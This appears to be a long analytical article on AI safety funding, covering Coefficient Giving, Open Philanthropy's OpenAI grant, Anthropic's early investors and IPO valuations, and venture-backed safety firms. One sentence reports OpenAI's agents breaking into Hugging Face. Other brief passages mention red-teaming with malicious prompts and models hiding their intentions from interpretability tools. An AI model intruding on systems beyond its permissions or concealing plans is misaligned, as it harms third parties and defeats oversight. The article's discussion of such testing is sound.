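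Coefficient Giving has deliberately sped up its grantmaking. It said in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, just 12 days after their first conversation, so that he could set up an institute. Coefficient argues that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and that money is more useful to an organisation today than in two years. If that forecast is right, the delay from a six-month review could do more harm than the mistakes the review would prevent. Otherwise, Coefficient will have given up some scrutiny for no benefit.

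Judging these decisions only by how many days they took would be unfair, because funders have known researchers like Irving for years, whereas in 2016 they had hardly anybody who could assess MIRI. But a record of good research doesn't show that someone can usefully spend $160 million, and nobody in AI safety had run an independent research group on that scale.

Coefficient has too few people to choose its grants. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient's AI grant-making teams, or about $23 million each if Coefficient gives away the expected $1 billion in 2026. That spring, Coefficient told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Several earlier recruits had come straight from university or graduate school. Coefficient extended the deadline because too few people had applied, and said that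 if it hired one person fewer, the money that person would have directed would usually stay in an account for another year.

One of SFF's occasional recommenders was puzzled that Coefficient didn't copy SFF's approach. SFF hires people part-time, and within a month or two they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The recommender argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. A senior member of Coefficient's staff replied that his team spends much of its time deciding which organisations ought to exist and finding people to start them, which takes far longer than choosing among applications. He added that some groups that seemed underfunded were waiting in a queue, or could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. His reply explains why the work is slow, but not why Coefficient couldn't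 hire temporary staff to clear the queue.

### Paying for disagreement

A funder may review its grants carefully and still be wrong about the belief behind all of them. Two funders offered money to people who could persuade them to change their minds.

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business, published its own probabilities for several claims about AI. It estimated, for example, that if people built AI able to do nearly all human work, there was a 15 per cent chance they would lose control of it, with catastrophic results. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that substantially changed one of these probabilities in either direction. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned before awarding the prizes. Publishing the probabilities first made it harder for the fund to claim that it had agreed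 with its critics all along, though the fund would still have decided for itself whether an argument had changed its mind.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, offering $225,000 in prizes for essays on how soon such AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Both first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to sceptical essays. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that people who expected AI either to make them rich or to kill them within 30 years would have little reason to save, which would make interest rates high after inflation. Rates were not high, so investors apparently expected neither. Quintin Pope criticised an argument from human evolution that some people at MIRI had used to suggest that an AI's abilities might suddenly outpace its good behaviour. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that an AI was less than 1 per cent likely to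 become deceptive by default.

The judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning essays. Open Philanthropy announced no change of course as a result, and its spending on AI safety has since grown several times over. The contest could still have been sincere, since a donor who thought a grant was worth a hundred times its cost could halve her estimate of the danger and still make the grant. But for the same reason, even an excellent critical essay was unlikely to change funding much unless it persuaded the judges that the danger was negligible or that the grants were useless, and the contest did not ask about the grants.

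### Looking back at old grants

Some funders pay for research after it is finished. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, and by the end of September 2026 it had awarded $75,000 in prizes for completed work. SFF has offered $5 million to $20 million to whoever starts a system in which frontier labs inspect each other under independent supervision. Checking whether an inspection has taken place is easier than predicting whether a proposal will succeed. However, a researcher who needs a salary this year can't rely on a prize they might win next year, and judges still have to decide whether the finished research made anyone safer.

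Public retrospective evaluations of ordinary grants are rare. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere evaluated 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019, relying mostly on public information. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had gone worse, and he found too little information to judge the other six. That is a much better record than a funder should expect if nine out of ten bets fail. But success here mostly meant that people had done good work of the kind they had proposed, so a grant could succeed without affecting the danger from AI.

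Coefficient presumably knows much more about its own grants than outsiders do. It tells prospective staff that they will benefit from over a decade of seeing what its grants did or did not achieve, and from information that grantees share only with funders. Some of this has to stay confidential, because grantees would be less frank if they expected their admissions to be published. But outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Coefficient has become better at choosing grants since 2016, when it published its doubts about MIRI in detail. In 2026 a critic within effective altruism was still asking for a public account of what had gone wrong with Coefficient's grant to OpenAI.

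## What happened when safety-minded funders backed AI companies?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, 60 times as large as its first grant to MIRI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, and Dustin Moskovitz bought shares in the newly founded Anthropic. Each time, people who feared what AI might become gave money to an organisation building it. They had to hope that their involvement would do more to make AI safer than their money would do to speed it up.

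### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI was then a young non-profit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed a partnership. Open Philanthropy would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

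Open Philanthropy wrote that this partnership mattered more to the case for the grant than what the money would pay for. It wanted to be close to one of the few groups that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

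This reasoning suited a funder that had just struggled to judge MIRI's research, because a board seat could be useful whichever research turned out to matter. But the seat would help only if Karnofsky could change what OpenAI did.

According to the disclosure at the end of the grant page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, so some of the advice to support OpenAI may have come from people who worked there. The advice was probably right, since OpenAI did become one of the leading labs. But readers could not tell how much of Open Philanthropy's trust in OpenAI's leaders came from evidence rather than friendship.

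Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money mattered little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, namely the public support of a funder known for worrying about AI. Open Philanthropy knew that grants send signals, because it had chosen the size of its first MIRI grant largely for the signal it would send.

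### What Karnofsky could change

Karnofsky held the board seat for a few years. A defender of the grant later reread correspondence from 2016, talked to Karnofsky, and wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The defender was unsure what could legally be made public and named no decision that Karnofsky had changed, but pointed out that it is hard to show what any single director has changed.

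Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing the risks of AI. It would hold informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years if it considered renewing the grant.

In 2019, within the three years that the grant covered, OpenAI created a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis and several colleagues later left to start Anthropic. Moskovitz, whose money had paid for the grant, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times report that is partly reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to resign and he was back within days.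 A majority of the board could not enforce that decision, so a single director could hardly have kept OpenAI on a course its leaders and investors didn't want.

Whether the grant did harm depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. The defender gave "effectively 0%" to the possibility that OpenAI would not have got started. More likely, it would have raised its next money and created the for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. A critic replied that research at the frontier is unpredictable, so extra money buys extra chances. He or she compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a breakthrough. The effect of $30 million then depends on how much the lab already has:

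| Money the lab already has | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | With the grant |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The grant probably sped OpenAI up only a little, because its first donors had pledged up to $1 billion, though pledges are not always paid in full. It probably also gave Open Philanthropy little influence. The defender wrote that new organisations routinely offer board seats to major funders, and that Altman had been inviting Open Philanthropy to join in rather than selling it a seat. OpenAI had little reason to expect a seat offered so casually to constrain it much.

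### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's founders had seen this happen from the inside. Tallinn believes they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He led the Series A round in May 2021. Moskovitz also invested, on Karnofsky's advice according to one account. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that the round's stated purpose was to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control.

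Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the best-known effective altruists, led Anthropic's Series B in April 2022. He put in $500 million of the $580 million and received non-voting shares. Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time and said it would spend the money on infrastructure for studying increasingly powerful models. Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* reports that he had taken the money he invested from customers of his exchange, FTX. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

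Ordinary investors then took over the funding. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that in 2023 Spark Capital became the first venture firm to lead one of Anthropic's rounds, when several others were more interested in OpenAI. Google joined that round, and Amazon committed up to $4 billion a few months later. The table combines Singh's account with share prices from Forge's *Anthropic stock*, adjusted for a ten-for-one share split in September 2026. The Series B price is calculated from the number of shares FTX held.

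| Round | Date | Raised | Led by | Valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | $461 million | – |
| Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | $3 billion | $1.12 |
| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | $4.5 billion | $1.12 |
| Series D | Late 2023 | Over $750 million | Menlo Ventures | $18 billion | $3.00 |
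| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed | $61.5 billion | $5.61 |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | Iconiq | $183 billion | $14.10 |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC and Coatue | $380 billion | $25.91 |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter and three others | $965 billion | $58.90 |

Anthropic raised $704 million in its Series A and B rounds, about 0.5% of the $141 billion it raised before going public. If safety-minded investors had a large effect on the company, it was at the beginning.

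### What an early stake was worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Earlier reports of $81 billion leave out extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

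The shares first traded at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (Мінфін, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian finance site. The next day they fell back to near $83 before closing at $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), and within days they had fallen below the listing price.

Later funding rounds can reduce an early investor's percentage of a company, which is called dilution. The table shows that between the Series D and the Series E, Anthropic's valuation more than tripled, but its share price less than doubled. The value of an early stake is therefore the investor's original percentage multiplied by the fraction retained through each later round and by the final valuation.

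FTX's stake is the easiest early one to work out because its sale in bankruptcy revealed the number of shares, about 44.5 million, or 445 million after the split. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* uses a total of 16.9 billion Anthropic shares before the listing. Anthropic then issued 1.4 billion more, bringing the total to 18.3 billion.

- After the Series B, FTX owned 13.56 per cent.
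- By early 2024 this had fallen to 7.84 per cent, which is 58 per cent of the original share.
- After the listing it would have been 445 million ÷ 18.3 billion = 2.43 per cent, which is 31 per cent of the 2024 share.

At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.52 trillion, so the stake would have been worth:

13.56% × 0.58 × 0.31 × $1.52 trillion = $37 billion

Multiplying 445 million shares by $83 gives the same answer. New shares do not reduce the number an investor already holds, so Мінфін is wrong to caution that this kind of calculation ignores later dilution. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) does ignore dilution. It applies the 2024 percentage to a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes its figure about three times too high.

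FTX's administrators sold the shares between March and June 2024 for about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid, so they never had the $37 billion. They used the proceeds to repay creditors. The buyers included funds linked to Abu Dhabi. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Jane Street, the trading firm where he had once worked, also bought shares. The largest investment an effective altruist made in Anthropic therefore mostly enriched ordinary financial firms.

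The Series A is harder to value, because published accounts don't make clear whether the $461 million valuation includes the $124 million of new money. If it does, the investors bought 124 ÷ 461 = 26.9 per cent of the company. If not, they bought 124 ÷ 585 = 21.2 per cent. The Series B left them with about 84 per cent of that, and FTX's shares suggest that later rounds and the listing left 18 per cent of the remainder:

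- 26.9% × 0.84 × 0.18 × $1.52 trillion = $62 billion
- 21.2% × 0.84 × 0.18 × $1.52 trillion = $49 billion

Every dollar invested in the Series A was therefore worth roughly $400 to $500 at the listing price, if the investor had kept all the shares. Tallinn's stake is not public. Anthropic's prospectus did not have to name investors who held less than 5 per cent and were not selling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The prospectus does give Amazon's holding, which Zinner puts at 14.6 per cent after the listing, not counting the extra shares available to the banks. That holding is worth about $220 billion. Amazon had invested around $8 billion by the end of 2024, as Fortune (2026) reports, and at least $5 billion more in 2026.

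### Would Anthropic have raised the money anyway?

Critics say Tallinn and Moskovitz helped start another company in a race that the two men themselves thought dangerous. Without them, these critics argue, Anthropic would have been harder to start. If the whole AI safety community had opposed the company, its founders might have lost much of their support and perhaps some recruits. Buying shares in a company also seems to endorse it, and may make it harder for investors to criticise the company later.

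Tallinn has publicly replied that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He says that without him, Anthropic would most likely have taken venture capital from the start, as several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did, and that it might have got a better price. One of his critics accepted that by 2021 Anthropic could have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists. Tallinn acknowledges that having investors who shared the founders' worries may have helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure.

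The share prices give a little evidence about the Series B. FTX paid the same price per share in 2022 as Spark and the other Series C investors paid a year later, after ChatGPT had made AI companies fashionable. Bankman-Fried may therefore have paid a higher price than ordinary investors would have at the time, or been willing to invest more at that price. But the Series C price might have been higher if investors had not known that FTX's administrators would soon have a large block of shares to sell. The share prices also don't show what Anthropic could have raised in 2021, which is what Tallinn was talking about.

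If Tallinn is right that his money was replaceable, he did little to speed up AI by investing, but he also can't claim much credit for the existence of a safety-minded lab. His investment would then matter only for the profit and any influence he had as a shareholder. He says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. The profit could be very large, since even the lower estimate for the whole Series A is more than 25 times what philanthropists expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. He also says his shares gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations will be most needed.

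The weakness of this plan is timing. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn concedes that the money may come too late if very powerful AI arrives soon. Anthropic went public five and a half years after its Series A.

Tallinn also accepts that the criticism is fair if it is aimed at a policy rather than a single decision. One investor who declines may just make room for another, but if everyone who reasoned like him declined, the effect could be larger. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to seem to approve of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction, and he feared that owning shares would bias him in its favour. But he doubts that one person's choice is much evidence of what others will choose, so his refusal did not depend on the policy argument.

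Tallinn had similar worries and discussed them with Yudkowsky around the time he invested. He says that a world in which he had said no does not look obviously better to him. He also agrees that nobody can be sure whether the safety work he supported made up for any extra competition. SFF's recommenders repeatedly discuss this kind of uncertainty, about whether an effect is good or bad, when they consider grants. Tallinn thinks venture capitalists find such uncertainty hard to take seriously because outside AI they almost never have to ask whether a start-up will do more harm than good.

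Moskovitz sounds less comfortable with the result. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Whoever runs the non-profit still has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise. When the company listed, Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on its board, said that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. His statement is good evidence of what he wanted, but he did not say in it whether he thinks the investment made AI safer or more dangerous.

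### Anthropic's case for the frontier

Anthropic was founded on the argument that people who worry about AI should be at the front of its development. This rests on the assumption that somebody will build the most capable models anyway. If so, adding a careful lab could make the leading labs safer on average, and its researchers could study dangers that appear only in the most advanced systems. On its website for the listing, Anthropic also stresses the benefits that would be lost without AI, which it says could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach.

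A lab that makes this argument needs some protection from its own investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several safeguards. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to elect the other three. Amazon and Google have no votes on general matters.

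These arrangements may be the best result of Anthropic's early funding from safety-minded investors. Had venture firms put up the first $124 million, they might have insisted on more control, leaving the founders less free to limit the power of later investors. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a good general governance body than one built for AI safety. The early investors secured no lasting power over Anthropic for themselves and have to trust the founders, who kept it.

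### What would settle the dispute

Records from 2021 could help settle whether Anthropic needed Tallinn's investment. If venture firms had offered as much money on similar terms, Tallinn would be right that the company did not need him. If several had refused, or the first employees said they joined because of who the investors were, his critics would have a stronger case. Anthropic has presumably kept some of these records and could publish them with little effort.

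It is harder to find out whether Anthropic sped up the whole field. By 2026 it was clearly more than a follower. Singh reports that its coding product, Claude Code, helped it pull ahead of OpenAI for the first time. The answer depends on whether OpenAI or Google trained or released models sooner because of this, which they could probably show only by disclosing internal plans. Even if Anthropic did speed up the field, it might have done so just as much with different investors.

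Evidence that Anthropic made AI safer would have to include decisions that went against its commercial interests and that a more ordinary company would probably not have made. One possible example is its decision in April 2026 to limit access to a model called Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of what it could do in cybersecurity. Another is its opposition to the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the US government moved to restrict its government business. Both decisions hurt its business, but a cautious company with no interest in superintelligence might have done the same. The early investors deserve credit only if the founders would have had less freedom to act this way with different backers. Comparing Anthropic with labs that other former OpenAI staff started with venture capital would help, but there are only a few of them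 and they differ in many other ways.

Slowing down while its rivals did not would be much stronger evidence from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the company has ruled this out. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but says any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. In its filing, Anthropic also says it will lose to competitors unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI. Critics who expected Anthropic to race can fairly count this in their favour. Anthropic can answer that a lab that stopped alone would only give others the lead. It has made some form of this argument from the start, and its 2021 investors knew that.

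## What do venture investors buy when they back an AI safety company?

In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, which had not yet released a product. A month later Alice, an Israeli company that tests AI models for Anthropic and Google, raised $140 million. Both are AI safety companies in the broad sense, but Alice had customers and sales to show investors, while Safe Superintelligence had a famous researcher and his argument about how to build a machine more capable than people.

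### Tests and guards

Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet and now uses that archive to attack AI models. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) describes two kinds of work. Before a lab releases a model, Alice's researchers try to make it misbehave, for example with malicious prompts. After release, businesses that use the model set their own rules for it and run simulated attacks to find data leaks and rule violations.

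Alice says it is approaching $100 million in yearly recurring revenue, which is income it expects to continue from subscriptions and contracts. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that the funding round valued it at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers put the figure at $700 million to $800 million. The investors therefore paid roughly seven to ten times revenue, a multiple they could compare with those of other software companies. Apax Digital, which led the round, could make that comparison without an opinion about superintelligence. SentinelOne, a publicly traded cybersecurity company that sells to the same kind of customer as Alice, also bought a stake.

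WitnessAI, a Californian company that helps businesses monitor their AI agents, raised $58 million on a similar basis. The Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M* repeats the company's claim that its recurring revenue grew by more than 500 per cent in a year. Without a starting figure, this could mean growth from $1 million to $6 million or from $20 million to $120 million. Ashton Kutcher, the actor whose firm led the round, said that "tech doubt" holds businesses back from using AI, and he was betting that they would pay to have it removed.

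### Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells tools for looking inside AI models, began with two people and no product. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, became worried about advanced AI while running RippleMatch, a recruitment company he had co-founded. In an episode of The Delphi Podcast (*Mike McCormick*), the former venture capitalist Mike McCormick says that his non-profit, Halcyon, gave Ho and a colleague grants to leave their jobs. Halcyon also introduced them to AI researchers, and they then came across interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between the question and the answer.

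Ho's record mattered to ordinary investors too. Work-Bench had known him for more than eight years and had backed RippleMatch, according to the firm's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*. Less than a year after Goodfire's founding, Menlo Ventures led a $50 million Series A. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, a Menlo investor calls AI models "black boxes" and praises the company's "world-class team". This emphasis on the team fits the survey in which nearly half of venture firms ranked the management team above everything else.

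In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026). It already had a platform for examining models and changing their behaviour, which it used for its own research and with customers, but the investors were probably paying mostly for what interpretability might become.

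IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises a report that an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire that summer for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation. OpenAI was investigating security incidents that its own models had caused and wanted to understand the models' behaviour better. The two companies did not agree on a sale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee. A venture investor can thus make a large profit from a research team before its product has sold widely, if a larger company will pay enough for the team.

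In October Cammarata argued that the insides of AI models are more readable than they seem. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons, or basic computing units, in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 neurons and estimated that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this guarantees a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with others. It is also unclear whether the method will work on today's much larger models.

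This uncertainty matters less to an investor than to someone relying on Goodfire to prevent a catastrophe. A hospital might pay for a partial explanation of its model's mistakes because it can check whether they decrease, but nobody can easily check whether the same tool would catch a rare plot by a model hiding its intentions.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* On its website, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to release nothing before that product, so that short-term commercial pressure would not distract it.

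Investors could not value SSI by its sales, but Sutskever had helped create several of the most important AI systems of the previous decade. He also had a thesis, which is that today's language models cope badly with unfamiliar situations and that making them bigger brings diminishing returns. He therefore wants to find a way of learning that is closer to the brain's.

This is an argument about how to make AI more capable. If Sutskever is right, SSI could become very valuable whether or not its method is also safer. Suppose an investor thought SSI had a 3 per cent chance of one day being worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, and would otherwise be worth nothing. SSI's expected value would be 3% × $1.5 trillion = $45 billion, more than its $32 billion valuation, though dilution and years of waiting could cancel out the difference. Safety would matter to this investor only if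 an unsafe system could not be sold, or if it did so much damage that the shares became worthless.

*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Nvidia had rare access to SSI's secret research when it invested, and interprets the investment as a sign of important progress. Sutskever said SSI now had research worth doing on a larger scale. But the deal also moved SSI, which had mainly used Google's chips, to Nvidia's next generation of hardware, with about ten times as much computing power as before. A chip maker can benefit from winning such a customer even if the customer's research fails.

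Singh puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion, including Nvidia's money. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, and reported in August that the company might soon unveil a product after all. SSI is an extreme case, but other investors have also been buying people and ideas. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI research companies, founded within two years, that raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial.

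### Who pays to prevent a catastrophe?

Alice and WitnessAI have customers because a business that uses AI can lose money when it goes wrong. Suppose a bank is considering two safety products, each costing $1 million a year:

- The first protects its chatbot. A data leak would cost the bank $50 million, and the product reduces the yearly chance of one from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The bank saves 6% × $50 million = $3 million on average, so it buys the product.
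- The second reduces the yearly chance of a $10 trillion AI catastrophe by one in a million. This saves the world $10 trillion ÷ 1 million = $10 million on average. If the bank would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage, its own saving is $1,000, so it doesn't buy the product.

The second product does more than three times as much good as the first, but no customer of this size would pay for it. Ten thousand such companies could share the cost at $100 each, and each would gain $1,000. But each would do better still by letting the others pay, because a lower risk of catastrophe protects even companies that don't contribute. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says philanthropy can pay for public goods.

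A venture fund could still invest in the second product if the company found another use for it that customers would pay for. The company would then have a reason to put its best engineers on that use. Safety research that helps with both problems might do well, but research that helps only with the catastrophe would get whatever resources were left over.

### Insurance, liability and regulation

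The bank would decide differently if it, or the company that built the model, were responsible for more of the damage. McCormick thinks insurance can do some of this. Halcyon gave a career grant to the founder of the AI Underwriting Company and later invested in the company, which works with start-ups that sell AI agents to large businesses. They package the agent with an insurance policy that covers losses if, for example, the agent leaks data or misstates the customer's own rules. This gives the insurer a reason to measure these risks and demand safeguards.

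McCormick compares this to seat belts, which he says carmakers fitted because insurers insisted on them. Insurers did have an interest in fewer deaths, but in the United States a federal standard also required belts in new cars from 1968. Car insurers could also use data from a very large number of crashes to set their premiums. An insurer can collect similar data on chatbots that misstate a refund policy, but it has no past claims it can use to price a disaster caused by a superintelligent machine, and it would probably go bankrupt if it had to pay for one.

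Liability has a similar limit. If courts could make a lab pay for a catastrophe with everything it owned, a lab worth $1 trillion would save $1 trillion ÷ 1 million = $1 million on average by using the second product, just enough to cover the cost. A lab worth $50 billion would save only $50,000 and would not buy it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore works best against harm that is serious but small enough for the company to pay for, and it does nothing about a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

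Public pressure has already created work for safety companies. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other organisations to examine its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to a lawsuit by California and to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September.

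If governments made such assessments compulsory, investors could expect steady demand for them. But the assessments might not be good, because a lab might choose a lenient assessor, just as a company might choose a lenient auditor, unless the government also set standards or chose who did the work. Some of the work would also go to non-profits, in which investors cannot buy shares. METR and Transluce, two of the four organisations that OpenAI chose, are non-profits.

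### Investors who want to make AI safer

McCormick left a large venture firm in 2022, partly because he had to convince its investment committee of every unusual idea and partly because he thought venture capital was too narrow a tool for the problem. He started Halcyon as a non-profit and added a venture fund later. In its first two years, by his count, the non-profit helped start 16 organisations and companies, which raised about $250 million. Between a quarter and a third of the fund's investments have come from people it had already helped change careers.

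McCormick says that motivation matters most to him in a founder. He wants to back people who regard the work as their calling, and to avoid those who have merely noticed a large market. He also looks for projects that would be useful however AI develops. At one retreat, he and about twenty leaders in AI and AI security stood on a grid on the floor to show whether they wanted AI development to be faster or slower, and control of it to be centralised or spread out. McCormick says his own position on this grid changes, so he tries to fund things that people in every corner would want.

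It is reasonable to ask founders about their motivation, because a founder who cares only about profit will probably drop the safety work when it stops making money. But founders know which answer McCormick hopes to hear, and a sincere founder may later have to satisfy investors who never asked the question. Halcyon's non-profit might also be tempted to favour people who are likely to start a business, because donors' money can help to create companies whose shares its fund then buys.

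Jaan Tallinn, who invests through his firm Metaplanet, says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so an investment can serve his purpose just by making money. Some of Metaplanet's investments may also reduce risk directly. In November 2026, the firm co-led a $2.2 million round in Sequent, a London start-up whose AI searches for mathematical proofs that a program obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*). A separate checker that uses no AI confirms every step or rejects the proof.

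Sequent grew out of a flaw that its chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced into a programming tool for cryptocurrency software in 2021. Two years later attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former DeepMind safety researcher, offered to help prove the tool correct and is now Sequent's chief technology officer. He also co-wrote the one MIRI paper that had impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

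Curve became Sequent's first paying customer. Like the bank, it is buying protection against its own losses. The same method might one day help people trust code written by a very capable AI without having to take the AI's word for anything. Tallinn can therefore hope for both a financial return and a safety benefit from one investment, though only the return depends on customers like Curve.

A profitable company that does nothing for safety could still be worth owning for both Tallinn and Macroscopic, the Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit, if the company does no harm and the profits pay for grants.

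### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who would start new AI safety organisations. It has borrowed the vocabulary of venture capital, as the sizes of its awards in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* show:

| Stage | Amount | Usual period |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months |
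| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | – |

Founders can use Coefficient's pre-seed funding to develop an idea before they have set up an organisation. If the work is going well after three months, they can apply for seed funding without waiting for the first award to run out. Venture firms also fund companies in stages, but Coefficient can judge its own first award a success and make the second without persuading a new investor to join.

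Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* requires proposals to be direct attempts to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and founders must explain convincingly how their work would do that. The team says it wants people who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits, and who will pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own". It compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors.

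Coefficient will consider for-profit companies with a charitable purpose, but expects to fund only those that are public benefit corporations. Some people who encourage founders to start companies argue that paying customers give companies quick feedback that charities lack. Coefficient warns founders that "revenue won't necessarily track the impact you care about". Both are right, because a founder can learn from sales whether customers find a product useful, but not whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

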